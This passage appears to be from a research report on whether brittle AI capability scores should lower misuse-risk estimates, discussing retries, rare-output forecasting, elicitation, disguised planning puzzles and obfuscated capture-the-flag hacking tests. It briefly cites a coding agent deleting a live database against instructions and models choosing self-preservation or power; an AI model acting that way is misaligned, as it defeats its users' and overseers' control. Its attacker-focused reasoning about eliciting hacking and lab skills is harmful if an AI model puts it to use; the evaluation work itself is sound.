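Multiplying the step chances is correct if each is the chance of that step succeeding given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Scores from testing each step separately may not measure this. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time because a faulty tool ruins one run in five from beginning to end, while all other runs go perfectly. Then all ten steps succeed 80% of the time, not 11%. Conversely, a small unnoticed mistake at step two may make every later step harder and reduce the chance of success below 11%.

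An average over steps can mislead too. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 90%, which would imply a 35% chance that all ten steps succeed. The actual chance is 9%, because the weak step limits the whole plan. If a human expert can take over that step, the chance rises to 91%.

The result also changes a great deal if the actor can notice and repair mistakes. With reliable checking and one independent retry per step, a step that works 80% of the time on the first try succeeds 96% of the time. The ten-step plan then succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 90% for the system whose steps each work 90% of the time on the first try. If the actor cannot repair single steps but can restart the whole plan, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 68% for the first system and 99% for the second.

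Alternative routes have a similar effect. Jo and Wilson distinguish test questions that require all of several skills from those that can be answered with any one of them, and a threat model needs the same distinction. If a step has two independent routes that each work 80% of the time, an actor who can try both has a 96% chance of getting past it.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an AI agent's run as a series of moves between states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, until it ends in success or fatal failure. This allows for agents going back after noticing an error, which they often do and which a plain chain of steps describes poorly. The method uses records of past runs to estimate how often the agent moves from each state to each of the others, then calculates the chance of success within a given number of moves. On simulated records from seven agent designs, its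 predictions differed from the results on held-out runs by at most about 5 percentage points. The method has not yet been applied to step-by-step records from real agent benchmarks.

### When checking is slow or costly

Retries help only to the extent that the actor can test the results. CSIS notes that AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot yet replace the biological materials and physical experiments that the work requires. In research published in August 2026, scientists used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and obtained 16 viable ones. That success rate of about 5% was enough for expert researchers who could test hundreds of designs. Someone who could make and test only two would have roughly a 10% chance of any success, even with the same designs and laboratory skill.

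If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts needed for a success is 1/p. A fall in p from 20% to 10% therefore raises the expected number from five to ten. The extra attempts are trivial if each takes a minute, but they may end the project if each takes a month and uses up scarce material. A failed attempt may also injure the actor or attract attention, which the formula leaves out.

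Sometimes an actor has an easy but imperfect way to check answers. Suppose 20% of a system's answers are right, and the check accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An actor who keeps asking until an answer passes, and then acts on it, will be right 43% of the time (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24)). Asking more often does not raise this figure, because the check's errors limit it.

An actor who cannot check a model's answers might ask many times and take the most common one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. Taking the most common answer did not improve the model's performance on a test of practical laboratory knowledge or a test of troubleshooting. The method works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it does little when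 the right answer appears one time in five. Poor reliability is therefore a better reason to lower a risk estimate for laboratory work than for hacking, although only trials with people doing the laboratory work can show by how much.

### Rare successes among many queries

The retry calculations concern one person making a handful of attempts. A popular AI system may answer billions of queries a day, while a test contains hundreds or thousands. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting a model's behavior over many more queries than evaluators can test. The rare outputs studied were harmful information about dangerous substances and choices that favored gaining power or self-preservation.

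Their method rests on the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. A query that produced nothing harmful once may do so one time in a thousand. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
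4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as the top 1 in 90,000 for a deployment with 90,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and so relies on typical behaviour. The simpler method underestimated the highest elicitation probability for harmful information 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Their forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, a factor of about 250, for the simpler method.

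Averages can be useful even for rare events. If evaluators knew the true average elicitation probability over all the queries people will send, they could put it into the retry formula and get the correct chance that at least one randomly drawn query produces the behaviour. But a small test usually misses the queries that account for most of that average. Suppose one query in 10,000 always works and the others never do. A test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing all the working ones, in which case the measured average is zero. Among 90,000 random queries, at least one success is practically certain.

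Jones and colleagues' method would also fail in this example, because it needs a gradual rise towards the highest probabilities, which is absent here. The method helps when the best test queries already work slightly better than the rest, and the best of a larger set would work better still.

An average success rate also doesn't account for users finding and reusing a query that works. If one of 1,000 queries works half the time and the others never work, the average is 0.05%, the same as if every query worked once in 2,000 attempts. But someone who finds the working query and can reuse it has a 50% chance of success on each later attempt. If users share the query, others get the same chance without having to search for it.

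Two limits of this work matter for capability tests. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble those in later use, although they note that real adversaries may adapt. They also measured whether a model gives out certain information, not whether it can solve a hard problem. A model trained to refuse may hold the information and release it rarely, but a model that lacks a skill may never succeed, however many people ask. Evaluators could apply the same method to variants of a difficult task by estimating the success rate on each and looking at the highest, but Jones and colleagues did not test the method on such tasks.

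### Ruling in and ruling out

One verified success on a fresh task shows that the system can do that task at least sometimes under the test conditions. Evaluators must verify the result independently, for example by checking that a program does what it should, and the task must be too hard to solve by luck, which rules out a single multiple-choice question. Later failures on altered versions of the task affect the estimates of how often the system succeeds and how widely the skill extends, but they do not change the finding that it can do the original task.

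*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) formalizes this idea in a model that uses tests to estimate a lower bound on what AI systems can do. Each success on a harder test raises the bound, and additional failures do not lower it. Averaging successes with failures would lower the estimate, which is a reason not to average when assessing whether a capability exists at all.

Altered tasks can give reasons to discount a model's score, but they can also help establish that the model has a capability. If the original task has been public for years, success on a counterfactual variant is much better evidence of skill than success on the original.

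Failure is harder to interpret than success, because it may come from weak elicitation or any of the other causes of a drop. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a system has a capability, and their test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 1% of the time when it is absent. After a success, the probability that the system has the capability rises to 96%. After a failure, it falls only to 15%. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 95%, a failure would lower the probability to 2%.

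Failure is evidence of inability, but its strength depends on how well evaluators elicited the capability. Repeated failures add less evidence than they seem to. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that no success in the observed runs does not mean a zero chance of success. A system with a 20% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and at the 95% confidence level, ten failures are compatible with any chance up to 26%. The paper also says that success over repeated attempts neither predicts nor limits how well a system will perform after further training.

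Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that the version of gpt-oss intended for release scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After they trained a copy to comply and to do as well as possible in biology, the copy scored higher than human experts on that test. But it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. This shortfall is much better evidence of a missing ability than the zero was.

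An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to show how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system lacks dangerous cyber skills, calls for a written account of the elicitation, transcripts of individual runs, and an independent review of both. It treats further training as supporting evidence, but notes that better training examples might have produced a better result. It therefore sets the threshold low enough to leave a margin for capability that the evaluators missed. If evaluators lower the score for brittleness before comparing it with the threshold, they use up some of that margin.

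### Whether brittle scores should count for less

The best published support for discounting comes from work on ordinary uses of AI. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They argue that an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent behaves consistently when a task is repeated, copes with rephrased requests and faulty tools, and can predict when it is likely to fail. As a practical example, they cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

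Rabanser and colleagues do not discuss danger scores and exclude deliberate attacks from their study, but their argument is easy to extend. An attacker's tools also return errors, and an attacker's network also differs from the test network. If a benchmark overstates what an honest company gets from an agent, it probably overstates what a criminal gets too. This argument is most convincing for a long operation in which the agent works alone and one mistake exposes the operation, as in the ten-step chain.

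The best replies also come from their own framework. They treat reliability as separate from capability and write that a highly capable system can be unreliable, so low reliability is not in itself evidence of low capability. Several of their measures would also mislead an evaluator who multiplied a danger score by them. Their robustness measure is the ratio of perturbed to clean score, capped at 1, so it doesn't reflect improvements on perturbed variants, which an attacker would look for. Their measure of consistent outcomes gives a task the value (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0, although only the second could help an attacker.

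Rabanser and colleagues also exclude their safety measure, which tracks how often and how badly an agent breaks its constraints, from the overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would otherwise look fine. The same reasoning applies to an agent that succeeds at a catastrophic task 1% of the time.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the strongest argument against lowering a risk estimate because of poor robustness. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the best a system can do, and a system that fails a test could succeed with better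 tools, further training or new ways of interacting with it. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. With better supporting software from another team, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Lowering the 5% further for poor robustness would have made the estimate less accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss altered tasks, and their argument does not cover every reason to discount a score. A success sets a lower bound on ability only if it was genuine, so evaluators should still correct scores for contamination. The ten-step chain's 11% is the estimated chance that a particular plan succeeds, and a developer may need that figure even if nobody knows the upper limit of the system's ability.

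Another reply is that the argument, taken to its logical end, would prevent any failed test from lowering a risk estimate, so every system would count as dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this conclusion. They say evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. But they make an exception in principle for misuse of existing systems, because evaluators then need to consider only the capabilities that human attackers could elicit. If evaluators are better than the attackers at eliciting capabilities, their failures are evidence of lower risk.

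Wallace and colleagues tried to meet this condition by using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to imitate a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also hold that poor performance on simulated networks strongly indicates that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which failure becomes strong evidence once elicitation is good enough.

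The remaining dispute is about how often evaluators can outdo attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but doubt they can outdo states, whose abilities are secret. They also point out that evaluators lose most of their advantage once a model's weights are stolen or published, because attackers can then run and retrain the model as freely as the evaluators did.

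## Experiments with altered reasoning and planning puzzles

A failed test is stronger evidence of inability when evaluators have elicited the system's best performance. Puzzles are convenient for studying how much this matters because researchers can change one feature at a time, write as many new puzzles as they need, and often check the answers with a program. Experiments since 2023 also cover several generations of models, so researchers can see how long a finding of brittleness holds.

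### Familiar tasks with changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on counterfactual variants of 11 tasks. The models had to add numbers in base 9, judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, and work out the output of programs in an invented language identical to Python except that list numbering starts at one instead of zero. Each variant changes the answers but not the method of solution, so a model that has learned a general method of addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

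GPT-4 did much worse. These are its scores when asked to reason step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists numbered from one | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One of the matching rules changed | 100% | 61% |
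| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Half of the openings in the chess task were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 scored barely higher. It kept real ability on other tasks. For example, it solved more than a third of the base-9 sums, which a random guess would almost never get right.

A model could fail these variants because it misread the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked easier questions that depend on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of those correctly and always located the swapped chess pieces correctly, so misreading explains little of its drop in accuracy.

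Extra difficulty is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But sums in base 8 also have more digits than sums in base 10, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 against 38.6% in base 9. Programmers use base 8 far more often than base 9, so familiarity probably accounts for much of the difference.

Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% and cut its relative loss from 61% to 12%. The gains had begun to level off by then, so further examples would probably not have closed the gap. Allowing retries also reduced the relative loss. On 53 programming problems where an ordinary Python solution fails under the new numbering, GPT-4's success rate on one attempt fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, a relative loss of 51%. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts fell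 from 93.3% to 64.9%, a relative loss of 30%.

On most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests remain useful. One exception was a task about placing objects by compass direction. GPT-4 scored 98% with the usual compass and 9% with the compass rotated 180 degrees, although it could always state the new directions. PaLM-2's score rose from 84% to 91%. The two companies may have trained their models on different material, with the rotated compass appearing more often in PaLM-2's.

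### A dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers then disagreed about what such a failure means. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many kinds of analogy problem. Hodel and West, and later Lewis and Mitchell, shuffled the alphabet on which some of these problems depend. GPT-4 did worse, and they inferred that it had succeeded earlier because its training data contained similar problems.

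One problem uses a shuffled alphabet in which one stretch runs "k w b f z t" and a later one "q a h v g m". If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", what does "k w b f" become? The last letter has moved two places, from v past g to m. Moving f two places, past z, gives t, so the answer is "k w b t". Solving this requires an analogy, but also accurate counting through an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly.

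In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested whether counting was the obstacle by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. It usually used them to count, though nobody had told it to. It made 50 errors on 120 problems, which was statistically indistinguishable from the performance of 196 people. Without programs it did significantly worse than people. A second shuffled alphabet, which the researchers made up for this test, gave nearly the same result as the first, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

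The version of GPT-4 that could run programs also wrote out its reasoning at length, whereas the version without programs had to answer immediately and without explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from the room to reason. The errors do support the counting explanation, though. On one type of problem, GPT-4 failed nine times out of ten even when it could run programs, and it used a program to measure the gap between letters only in the case it got right.

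The critics correctly measured what GPT-4 could do without tools, but their conclusion about analogies went beyond that measurement, because one weak step can spoil an answer that depends on several skills. Users could easily overcome this particular weakness because running programs was a standard feature of the product.

### Blocksworld under other names

Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. It became a standard test of whether language models can plan, and early models did badly on it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, recount that a series of influential studies found language models unreliable even on simple planning tasks. When researchers disguised the names in the puzzle, some early models could not solve a single task. The Blocksworld problems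 in PlanBench, a widely used collection, are small, with at most five blocks and solutions that need at most 16 steps. Several researchers concluded that language models only match patterns and cannot plan.

A four-block task from the prompts of Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, makes the disguise easy to follow. At the start, block b1 is on b4, b4 is on b2, and b2 is on the table. Block b3 stands alone. The goal is to have b2 on b1 and b4 on b3. Six steps are enough, and the third column gives the same steps with made-up names:

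| Step | Original names | Disguised names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b1 b4 | qev r8 k9 | The hand holds b1 |
| 2 | put-down b1 | lum r8 | b1 is on the table |
| 3 | unstack b4 b2 | qev k9 t2 | The hand holds b4 |
| 4 | stack b4 b3 | dax k9 w5 | b4 is on b3, as required |
| 5 | pick-up b2 | fip t2 | The hand holds b2 |
| 6 | stack b2 b1 | dax t2 r8 | b2 is on b1, as required |

The model also receives the rules in disguised form. The original "pick-up" rule requires the block to be on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand to be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block and those three conditions are false. In the disguised version, "fip" requires "vab" and "soo" to be true of an object and "hesk" to be true. Afterwards "nurl" is true of the object and the other three are false.

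Anyone who has handled a pile of books knows that the top ones have to come off first, but when the names are disguised, a solver must work this out from the rules. Conventional planning programs search through the possible states and never use the meaning of the names, so they solve both versions equally well.

The disguise is a meaning-preserving perturbation, since the rules and solutions stay the same. But a lower score on disguised tasks does not show that the original score was too high. A model can legitimately use its knowledge of how stacks behave, and someone planning a real operation can usually draw on similar knowledge, because the files, machines and chemicals have meaningful names. The disguise is more useful for learning how a model solves the puzzle than for correcting its score.

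### 360 new planning tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test. An earlier version of their paper covered models from 2025, and the current one adds Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took eight types of planning problem from a 2023 competition for planning programs. These include Blocksworld, Sokoban (where a worker pushes boxes around a grid), and problems about running a lift, delivering packages and directing planetary rovers. They generated 45 new tasks for each type, or 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have over a thousand steps.

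Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, along with two solved examples from other types of problem and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A validation program checked that the rules allowed every action in the plan and that the plan reached the goal. For the disguised version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings.

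| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner tested) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 competition. With random names, it solved only three fewer. Its performance varied by type of task: it solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 of the rover tasks, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners ran on a single processor and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large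 clusters of specialised chips.

Relative loss has generally fallen as models have improved, but a model's score with the original names does not determine it. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of tasks with those names, but their relative losses were 41% and 12%. If the disguise had made every task harder by the same amount, the two losses should have been about equal. DeepSeek-R1 probably relied more on the names, although the two models were also good at different types of problem. The decline has also not been steady, as Gemini 3 Pro solved far more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had a slightly larger relative loss.

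The models ranked in the same order on both versions of the test, so the disguised version added nothing for an evaluator who wanted to know only which model plans best. It did show how much each model depended on familiar words.

### Memory and extra reasoning

Random names leave the structure of a problem visible. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which Google's interface makes available, that the model often worked out which puzzle it was solving. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, the package deliveries and Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on a floor, but it never recognised the other four.

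| Types of problem | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that the model recognised | 104 | 97 | 7% |
| Four that it did not recognise | 141 | 134 | 5% |

If the model had relied on memorised methods for each type of puzzle, it should have lost many more tasks when it failed to recognise the puzzle than when it recognised it. It lost seven in each group, which is good evidence that recognising the puzzle was not the main source of its success. The tasks were new, so it also cannot have memorised their solutions.

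The comparison has weaknesses. The model might use a remembered method without naming the puzzle in its reasoning. The net losses also combine larger changes in opposite directions. Among the recognised puzzles, the model solved seven fewer Floortile tasks but four more package deliveries. It had only one attempt per task, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The model may also have learned general planning methods from many other puzzles in its training data, though that would be a real skill it could apply to problems it had not seen.

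In Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom. Unlike a memorised answer, this well-known method works on any Blocksworld task, including new ones, though it can waste many moves.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), so it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens. Only a run with a higher limit could show how many of the 14 lost tasks it would solve. The disguise may therefore matter little to an actor who can pay for more reasoning.

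### A larger loss in an older model

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a model Alibaba released in 2024, on 40 Blocksworld tasks with at most eight blocks. They replaced the names of actions and properties in stages and checked every plan in a simulator.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
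|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never refused or left an answer blank. It made more errors as the names changed, giving actions in the wrong form or when the rules did not allow them. The tasks were otherwise identical at every stage, so only the name changes or chance could have caused the decline. With 40 tasks, chance variation is considerable, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly.

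A second experiment by Debnath and colleagues is a reason for more caution. The same model solved 30% of another set of 40 ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of a separate set with disguised names. The researchers have no explanation for this. The comparison is weaker than the one in which only the names changed, because the two sets contained different tasks. But the fall from 67.5% to 30% on ordinary tasks shows how much a score from 40 puzzles can depend on which puzzles are chosen.

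Qwen's relative loss was 41%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's and seven times Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two studies do not contradict each other, because their models and conditions were very different:

| | Debnath and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Open model from 2024 | Frontier model from 2026 |
| Room for an answer | 2,048 tokens in total | Up to 65,536 tokens of reasoning |
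| Blocksworld tasks | At most 8 blocks | Up to 477 blocks |
| Solved examples in the prompt | None | Two, from other types of problem |
| Names replaced | Actions and properties | Actions, properties and objects |

Qwen's tasks were smaller and less heavily disguised than Gemini's, yet its performance fell more. The likely reasons are that Qwen is a weaker model and had a small reasoning allowance, but separating the two would require running Qwen with a larger allowance or Gemini with a smaller one. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about the leading commercial models. Their 2026 study tested a model from 2024, so its publication date can mislead.

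### Other disguises and outside help

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a problem about a network of points and links, with the table as a central point and each stack as a branch. "Unstack b1 b4" became an instruction to detach point n1 from point n4. Words such as "detach" still have their usual meaning, but nothing in the description suggests blocks or a table.

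In another test, Gemini 3 Pro had to find blocks buried in different stacks and assemble them into one tower. In the ordinary version, it produced the shortest possible plans for some tasks with over 100 target blocks. In the network version, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 target blocks and failed consistently above 150. In a second series, where the stacks grew both taller and more numerous, the model began making mistakes on smaller tasks in the network version but also solved some larger tasks than it had in the ordinary one. The unfamiliar description made the model less reliable but did not clearly lower the limit on what it could solve.

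Bohnet and colleagues changed the structure of the puzzles by placing two target blocks in each stack instead of one, so that the model could no longer treat every stack as a separate problem. The model still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved in the fewest possible steps fell from 21% to 10%. A test that recorded only whether each task was solved would have missed this decline. Extra steps matter more in a break-in than in a block puzzle, because each one is another chance of being discovered.

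Models of similar age can differ greatly. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on the disguised Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench (*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, 2025). Unaided, GPT-5.4 solved 33% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%. The researchers then let each model translate the task into the formal planning language, correct its translation and pass it to a conventional planner. With this help, GPT-5.4 solved 100%.

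Another language model marked these answers by comparing them with a reference solution, which is less reliable than running each plan in a simulator. It may have rejected some valid plans because they differed from the reference. But it marked Gemini 3 Flash's answers the same way, so poor marking is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models.

A risk assessment that treated GPT-5.4 as less dangerous because of its 33% result would be relying on a limitation that free software removes. Conventional planning programs have been available for decades and need only a correct statement of the problem. An actor who can get that statement from the model can use one of these programs to find the plan. The programs help only when someone can write down all the rules of the problem, which is possible for Blocksworld but rarely for an attack on a real organisation.

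### What a forecast would have got wrong

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 disguised tasks, while GPT-5 solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's special training for problems that require reasoning. They tested both models after GPT-5's release, so no evaluator had these exact figures in the spring of 2025. But many researchers had seen similar failures, and anyone who concluded from them that language models could not plan without familiar words would have been wrong within four months.

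Using an older model's relative loss to predict a newer model's perturbed score would also have failed:

| Loss taken from | Applied to | Predicted score with random names | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (100%) | GPT-5 | 0 | 152 |
| GPT-5 (26%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 182 | 231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (12%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 216 | 231 |

All three predictions are too low. The discount goes out of date as quickly as the score, so an evaluator has to measure it again for every new model.

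Results with the original names would also have misled a forecaster. GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of those tasks, and few people would have guessed from this that GPT-5 would solve 205. The mistake was to treat the failures of existing models as a limit on all language models. But the failures accurately described GPT-4.1 working alone, and a developer deciding whether to release that model could reasonably have relied on them.

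One possible defence of the early studies is that the later models succeeded because the test had become familiar. Researchers have written about disguised Blocksworld since at least 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. Wu and colleagues found that models do better on alterations that are common in public text, so an alteration that was strange in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026. A success on disguised Blocksworld therefore deserves less trust than one on a new kind of puzzle. However, familiarity does not easily explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 95% of its successes on the four types of problem that it never recognised.

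Despite the trend, not every current model is robust. Qwen 2.5-72B is still available for anyone to run, and GPT-5.4, working alone, failed two-thirds of a set of small disguised tasks. An actor who can choose will probably avoid such models, so risk depends more on the most capable system within the actor's reach than on the average one. One generation of models can reverse the result, so even the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released early in 2026, are a poor guide to models released later that year.

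### Missing information, accidents and opponents

In all these planning puzzles, the model knows everything about the starting position, every action has exactly the stated effect, and nobody else interferes. Three changes to the four-block task show how much this leaves out:

- **Hidden information:** the model does not know which block is under b4, and has to look before it can plan the remaining moves.
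- **Uncertain effects:** the hand drops a block one time in ten, so the model must notice the accident and make a new plan.
- **An opponent:** someone puts blocks back while the model is working, and gets better at it by watching.

A network intrusion can involve hidden information, uncertain effects and an opponent. The attacker does not know in advance which machines exist, an attempt to exploit a flaw may crash the program instead, and the defenders may notice and change the passwords. Laboratory work has no opponent in the usual sense, but it has many hidden causes and uncertain effects.

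Gemini 3.1 Pro and other leading models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of an accident, a 200-step plan would work about 13% of the time without repairs. Success would then depend mostly on noticing problems and changing the plan, which a puzzle that asks for one written answer does not test. Corrêa and colleagues also left out problems in which actions take time, quantities such as fuel or money matter, or only the shortest plan counts.

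Real work is easier than these puzzles in other ways. A model in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues had to write out hundreds of steps without testing any of them, and one mistake invalidated the whole plan. An agent on a real computer can try a command, read the error message and try another. It can also use tools, ask its user for help, and rely on meaningful names. A model may therefore fail a long disguised puzzle and still manage a shorter real task, or solve the puzzle but give up at the first unexpected error message.

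## Experiments with altered cybersecurity and biology tests

Developers judge risk from tests of hacking skill and biological knowledge, and researchers have altered some of these tests. In a set of security exercises, changing the names in a program's code had almost no effect on AI systems' performance, but heavily disguising the whole program made most of them fail. On a widely used biology test, models could answer almost a third of the questions without seeing them, which is a good reason to lower scores on that test.

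### Sixteen security exercises in 24 versions

A capture-the-flag exercise is a program or computer system with a deliberate security flaw. Anyone who exploits the flaw recovers a secret text, called the flag, which proves that they succeeded. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) altered 16 such exercises from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode, all of which use Python. Three of the exercises require writing code that decrypts a message, ten require working out or modifying what a supplied program does, and three require only running a supplied program.

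The tool Evolve-CTF rewrites a program without changing what it does. It can rename the program's parts, or add comments, loops, conditions or functions that don't affect the result. It can also combine these four kinds of addition, and run the program through an obfuscator, which makes code very hard to read. These options give 24 versions of each exercise, including the original. Evolve-CTF then runs the known solution on every version to confirm that it still works, so broken variants cannot explain the failures.

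Nine models took the test, among them GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four of them also ran with a high reasoning setting, which makes 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, with a command line and Python as tools. In each run it could submit up to three answers and use up to 200,000 tokens. Every row in this table therefore summarises 1,040 runs:

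| Version of the exercises | Success | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | – |
| Names changed | 97.3% | 1% |
| Comments added | 97.0% | 1% |
| Conditions added | 95.1% | 3% |
| Functions added | 94.3% | 4% |
| Loops added | 88.5% | 10% |
| All four additions | 64.0% | 35% |
| Names changed and all four additions | 55.7% | 43% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% | 71% |

Together, the four additions lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points, twice the sum of their separate losses (17 points). Evolve-CTF put fewer additions of each kind into the combined version to keep the program about as long as the others, so greater length does not explain the difference. An evaluator who tested each addition alone and added up the losses would have predicted a success rate of 81% instead of the actual 64%.

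Changing names also mattered more than the second row suggests. New names lowered the score by less than one point when the rest of the code stayed the same, but by seven points when the program also contained added loops and by eight when it contained all four additions. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but new names lowered the score in all five comparisons with added material. Perhaps a model doesn't need helpful names when it can read the whole program closely, but uses them to find the relevant part when it has to search through added code.

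### Easy exercises conceal part of the loss

In all 24 versions, the models almost always solved the three exercises that only require running a program. The alterations don't change what the program does, so running it still produces the flag, and the instructions suggest running it. Honarvar and colleagues see a strong case for dropping such exercises from tests of current models.

These three exercises also raise the average for every altered version. If the models solved them every time, the results for the other 13 were roughly as follows:

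| Version | All 16 exercises | The 13 harder ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% |
| All four additions | 64% | 56% |
| Obfuscated | 28% | 12% |

Obfuscation causes a relative loss of 71% on the full set and about 88% on the 13 exercises that require the model to understand code. The loss depends on the mix of exercises as well as on the models, which is one reason not to apply one benchmark's figure to another.

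### Missing skill or too small a budget

Most failed runs (97.9%) ended because the model reached the limit of 200,000 tokens. Only 1.1% ended with three wrong answers, and another 1% reached Intercode's message limit. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the alterations made the tasks require more work, often until the models ran out of tokens, but did not usually lead to wrong answers.

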